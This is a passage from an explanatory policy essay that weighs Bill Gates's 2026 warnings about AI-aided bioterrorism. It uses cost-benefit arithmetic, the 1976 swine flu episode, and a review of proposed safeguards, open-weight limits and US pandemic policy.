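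The estimate of annual deaths from natural pandemics is uncertain too. Leaving out HIV, which spread over decades and is not what most people mean by a pandemic, cuts it from 700,000 to about 260,000. Starting the count in 1918, when flu killed at least 50 million people, raises it to about 1.1 million. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the estimate falls to about 480,000, and an attack with a 0.3% annual chance would need to kill 160 million people to match it, rather than 233 million. Humans would also have caused one very large epidemic in a century, a rate of about 1% a year, which would make the experts' 0.3% look too low. But the additional risk would come from accidents, which Gates was not writing about.

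A higher average death toll would help Gates's case more than any of these changes. As Rees points out, rare extremes dominate the total. If one attack in ten killed a billion people, the average would be at least 100 million, however few the other nine killed. A designer could aim for a deadlier disease than nature tends to produce, but nobody can reliably predict from laboratory work how well a virus will spread among people, and a small secret group could hardly find out without giving itself away. Forecasters in the survey that Righetti used thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the history of natural ones would suggest, which is the opposite of what Gates's ranking requires.

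Gates's word "design" therefore matters. A group that used AI to copy a known flu virus would probably cause no more deaths than a natural flu pandemic, so such attacks would have to happen about as often as natural pandemics for bioterrorism to be the greater risk. In expected deaths, his claim depends on AI helping someone create a disease much worse than existing ones. In June, Anthropic judged that its strongest model did not yet have this ability, though with less confidence than before.

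## Deciding what to do about an uncertain warning

The typical specialist in the forecasting surveys put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year or less. A government could still be right to act on a chance that small, because the decision also depends on the size of the loss and the price of protection. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason, though most never have one.

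### Weighing a measure's cost against the risk

Cost-benefit analysts commonly recommend a measure when

probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss the measure prevents > cost of the measure

The probability and the cost must cover the same period, such as a year.

A stockpile of reusable face masks is a cheap example. Masks with a rubber seal and replaceable filters cost about $10 each and keep for about 20 years. The United States could buy one for each of 50 million essential workers for $500 million, or $25 million a year over the masks' life. Doubling that for storage and delivery gives $50 million a year. For the loss, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, counting deaths and ill health as well as lost output. Suppose a similar pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each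 year and the masks would prevent only 1% of the loss. The yearly benefit is then

0.02 × $16 trillion × 0.01 = $3.2 billion

or 64 times the cost. Someone who believed that natural pandemics were over for good, and gave a terrorist epidemic of the same size a 0.1% chance, would still expect a benefit of $160 million a year, more than three times the cost.

A ban on releasing the most powerful AI models as open weights would cost far more. Suppose American companies and researchers lost $10 billion a year because they had to pay for closed models or abandon some projects. The ban would do nothing about natural pandemics or attackers who don't need AI, so its benefit depends on the probability of attacks that only open models make possible. The share of those attacks it would prevent depends on what other countries do, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

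| Yearly chance of such an attack | Share of the loss prevented | Yearly benefit | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% (the United States acts alone) | $1.6 billion | No |
| 0.1% | 50% (China joins) | $8 billion | Not quite |
| 0.3% | 10% | $4.8 billion | No |
| 0.3% | 50% | $24 billion | Yes |

These inputs are illustrative, and 0.3% is a high estimate because it is the experts' median for human-caused epidemics of every kind. A deadlier attack would change the answer. With a 0.1% chance of an attack and 10% of the loss prevented, the ban breaks even if an attack would cost $100 trillion, about six times the figure from Cutler and Summers. The loss from the billion deaths that Gates mentioned in September would easily exceed that. But almost any measure looks worthwhile if the analyst assumes a large enough loss, so an argument that relies entirely on the worst case should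 be treated with suspicion.

Governments can also act in stages. A company can delay a release for six months while outsiders test the model, and still release it afterwards. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. A delay sacrifices much less than a permanent ban and gives researchers time to find out how large the risk is. The Active Site laboratory trial, for example, took about three months.

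### The false alarm of 1976

In February 1976 a new swine flu killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected as many as 230 other soldiers. Health officials feared a return of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so the government accepted liability for injuries. Starting on 1 October, health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in less than three months.

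The epidemic never came, and the virus hardly spread beyond the base. But doctors began to report Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all, and at least 25 people died. The government paid roughly $90 million in compensation, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

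Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in 1978, found that experts had privately estimated a 2% to 20% chance of an epidemic. Even 2% was enough to justify making a vaccine, because the flu of 1957 killed about 116,000 Americans, and a 2% chance of another like it comes to about 2,300 expected deaths.

The government's mistake was to decide in March to give people the vaccine as well as make it. By October the southern hemisphere had gone through a winter without a swine flu outbreak, so the danger was much smaller, but officials had not planned when to reconsider. An adviser had raised the possibility of stockpiling the vaccine and waiting. Had the government done so, the false alarm would have cost money but caused few, if any, deaths.

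In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action on AI and biosecurity before a crisis. The events of 1976 suggest that officials also need triggers for stopping. For example, a law restricting AI models could expire after two years unless new tests showed that the danger remained.

### Which measures depend on the AI claim

Someone who doubts everything Gates has said about AI still has good reason to support some of the measures now under discussion.

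| Measure | What it helps against | How far the case depends on Gates being right about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection in sewage, air and blood | Any outbreak | Not at all |
| Faster vaccines and spare factories | Any outbreak | Not at all |
| Masks and protective suits | Any outbreak | Not at all |
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Deliberate attacks, with or without AI | Slightly |
| Safety tests before a model's release | Misuse of AI, including cyberattacks | The claim has to be possible |
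| Mandatory monitoring of models that can design molecules | AI-aided attacks | Heavily |
| Limits on open-weight release | Misuse that companies cannot see or stop | Heavily, and on his claim about open tools in particular |

The risk of a natural pandemic is enough to justify the first three. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion more a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. Natural pandemics other than HIV have killed an average of about 260,000 people a year over the past century. If the money prevented a tenth of those deaths, each life saved would cost about $400,000. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and the evidence from COVID-19 supports it better for vaccine research than for the capacities on national checklists.

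AI does affect how governments should build some of these defences. A sensor that looks only for known agents could miss a new one. In September, Graham (2026) reported in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* that officials at the US Department of Homeland Security said emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents.

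Some specialists hope that strong defences would also discourage attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines controls on AI models, biological data and DNA orders with plans for detecting an outbreak, tracing who caused it and recovering from it. An attacker has less to gain from striking a country that can contain an epidemic and identify the culprit. This deterrent works best against states and organisations with political aims, and would do little to discourage the kind of loner Martin Rees worried about.

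The AI-specific measures don't depend on Gates's word either, because the developers' own assessments are better evidence. Anthropic has said that it can no longer give the assurance about its models that it gave in 2025, which is reason enough to test new models before release. A permanent limit on open-weight models needs stronger evidence, because it would be more burdensome and would also stop much harmless work.

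### What Gates proposed in 2026

In his August essay, Gates wrote little about preventing bioterrorism. He wrote that instructions for making weapons were already on the internet before AI became common, and that AI would make them easier to find and use. He first proposed that each country create bodies that could set priorities across government departments, and that a new international organisation borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He expected this to take years. His other two proposals, which concerned employment, were to reserve some jobs for people and to tax robots and AI tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use.

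Gates was more specific about biology when he discussed the essay with the technology news site GeekWire. He wanted mandatory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free ones, and rules to prevent a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He called this "kind of like common sense". But the requirement would cover a very wide range of models, because scientists use molecule-designing software mainly to look for medicines and materials, and general chat models increasingly help with the same work.

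In September, on *Meet the Press*, Gates said that the government should require developers to keep records of how people use their models. Osmonbekov reported him saying that an off switch would not be enough, because moderating bad behaviour takes "insight and records of what's being done". According to Constantin, Gates told Ezra Klein that open-source models could stay free and customisable, but would have to run on platforms where governments could check that the safeguards were still in place. Such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since nobody could run a private copy. In December he proposed banning some open releases, which is much the same idea stated more plainly.

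His remarks at the *Financial Times* summit in November were closer to his 2015 list. According to 凤凰网, he asked for large-scale monitoring of air, sewage and blood to catch epidemics early, and for common standards for judging AI companies' safeguards.

In his December letter, Gates turned some of this into requests to Congress. Fried (2026) reported in *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* that companies would share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators would have the power to enforce restrictions. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Stan's summary. Gates wanted one executive branch office to direct AI policy because responsibility was so scattered that it was often unclear "who has the lead on bioterrorism defense" (quoted by Faisal).

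Gates regretted not drawing more attention to his 2015 warning, and this time he is also trying to reach decision-makers earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he has vowed to raise AI, along with global health, in every conversation with a world leader.

### Objections to his proposals

Klein described to Gates what he called the governing view in Washington, that product liability and companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful, and it knows its models better than any regulator does. Gates replied that drugs, aircraft and cars also have to meet safety rules, and that anyone can switch off the monitoring in an open-source model.

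Liability also works poorly for catastrophes. No company could pay for damage on the scale of COVID-19, and damages beyond what a company owns add little deterrence. Victims would have to prove which model an attacker had used, and they might never find out if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. In 1976, insurers refused to cover liability even for a vaccine that the government had ordered.

Voluntary rules have achieved more than Gates's remarks suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their protections in 2025, though no law required it. But a more cautious company may lose customers to its competitors, and the government has little power to intervene. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, companies may submit their strongest models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but officials cannot turn the tests into a licensing requirement. "The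 whole thing seems so empty to me," Gates told GeekWire. He asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

Supporters of open models answer that openness helps defenders. Scientists can examine an open-weight model for flaws, adapt it to a rare disease and run it without sending patients' data to a company. Laboratories in poor countries can use it without paying for a subscription. The AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution described a possible compromise for biological design tools. The developers of Evo and ESM, two families of such tools, trained them without data such as the DNA sequences of viruses that infect humans. This made the tools much worse at dangerous tasks, but they remained good at useful ones. Researchers have therefore proposed ranking biological data by risk, on a scale like laboratory safety levels, so that most of it could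 stay open. However, someone with enough skill could retrain an open-weight tool on the missing data. Leaving out dangerous data is also harder for chat models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written.

Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate science, as Gates said of Anthropic's filters. This happens mostly because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. If one biology user in a million were planning an attack, a filter that stopped 99% of attackers and wrongly blocked 1% of everyone else would block about 10,000 innocent people for every attacker it stopped. A law that required such filters everywhere would extend these mistaken blocks to every model.

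Gates can consistently complain about filters and ask for monitoring. Under monitoring, scientists would lose some privacy because their work would be recorded, but they could carry on with it. Companies could also relax the filters for researchers whose identity they had checked, but some users would lie. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) points out that the users in the five cases Anthropic disclosed hid which countries they were in.

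The hardest objection to answer is that countries are unlikely to agree. Gates has said that an AI agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear agreements, according to Scott (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. AI models are harder to inspect than missiles because people can copy them onto a disk. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a discouraging precedent. It has been in force since 1975 but still has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. At the November summit, Gates said there was little point in acting without the United States and called the situation a deadlock. Trump had dismissed an effort to write AI guidelines for the G20 countries as a globalist plot, 凤凰网 reported.

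A narrower agreement may be possible, because a contagious disease would threaten China as much as the United States. In December Gates asked for cooperation with China on biological and cyber risks, and for progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. Measures that help against any outbreak, such as masks and sewage tests, don't depend on such a deal, because each country benefits from its own whatever its rivals do.

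Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places" in his August essay (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). Etzioni accepted a tax on robots that replace workers but compared a tax on tokens to taxing the keystrokes on a typewriter, because it would measure effort rather than lost jobs. He also feared that taxing American tokens would push users towards Chinese models. He wanted existing agencies to adopt better policies, because waiting for new agencies would contradict Gates's own demand for speed.

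Most of this concerns jobs, and Etzioni did not discuss Gates's ideas on biology. But his point about foreign competition also applies to limits on open-weight models, and Gates used to make it himself, telling ABC News in 2023 that pausing only "the good guys" would probably be self-defeating. The two men disagree less about new agencies than it seems, because a single office that decides who leads on bioterrorism could direct the existing agencies without replacing them. However, Gates admits that a new international body would take years to set up.

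### American policy in December 2026

The United States still relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In early August, the White House finalised the framework for its voluntary tests of new models, GeekWire reported. Trump has rejected calls for stronger government regulation and argued that the industry should regulate itself, according to 凤凰网.

There are many proposals for binding rules. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devoted an appendix to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. Some in the AI industry also want such rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ABC News in June that his company wanted the government to have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe technology, as Hutchinson reported. In his December letter, Gates endorsed more recent proposals from Amodei and OpenAI's leaders for restrictions and safety standards, according to Fried.

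Programs that prepare for outbreaks of any kind have meanwhile lost money and staff. Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO, which had lost its largest funder, cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In July 2025, the administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for disease surveillance in poor countries. The White House pandemic office, which Congress had created in 2022 to prevent a repeat of COVID-19, had almost no staff by mid-2025.

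The government also cut funding for vaccine research. In May 2025 the health department cancelled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic flus. In August it began winding down 22 RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Officials said that the technology did not protect well against respiratory infections and that they would fund other kinds of vaccine. But RNA technology had produced a COVID-19 vaccine in under a year, and Gates had singled it out in 2015.

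Other governments made some progress in May 2025, when WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, promising to cooperate on research and share vaccines more fairly. They left the most disputed part, how countries would share pathogens and the products developed from them, for later talks, and no country could sign until those talks finished.
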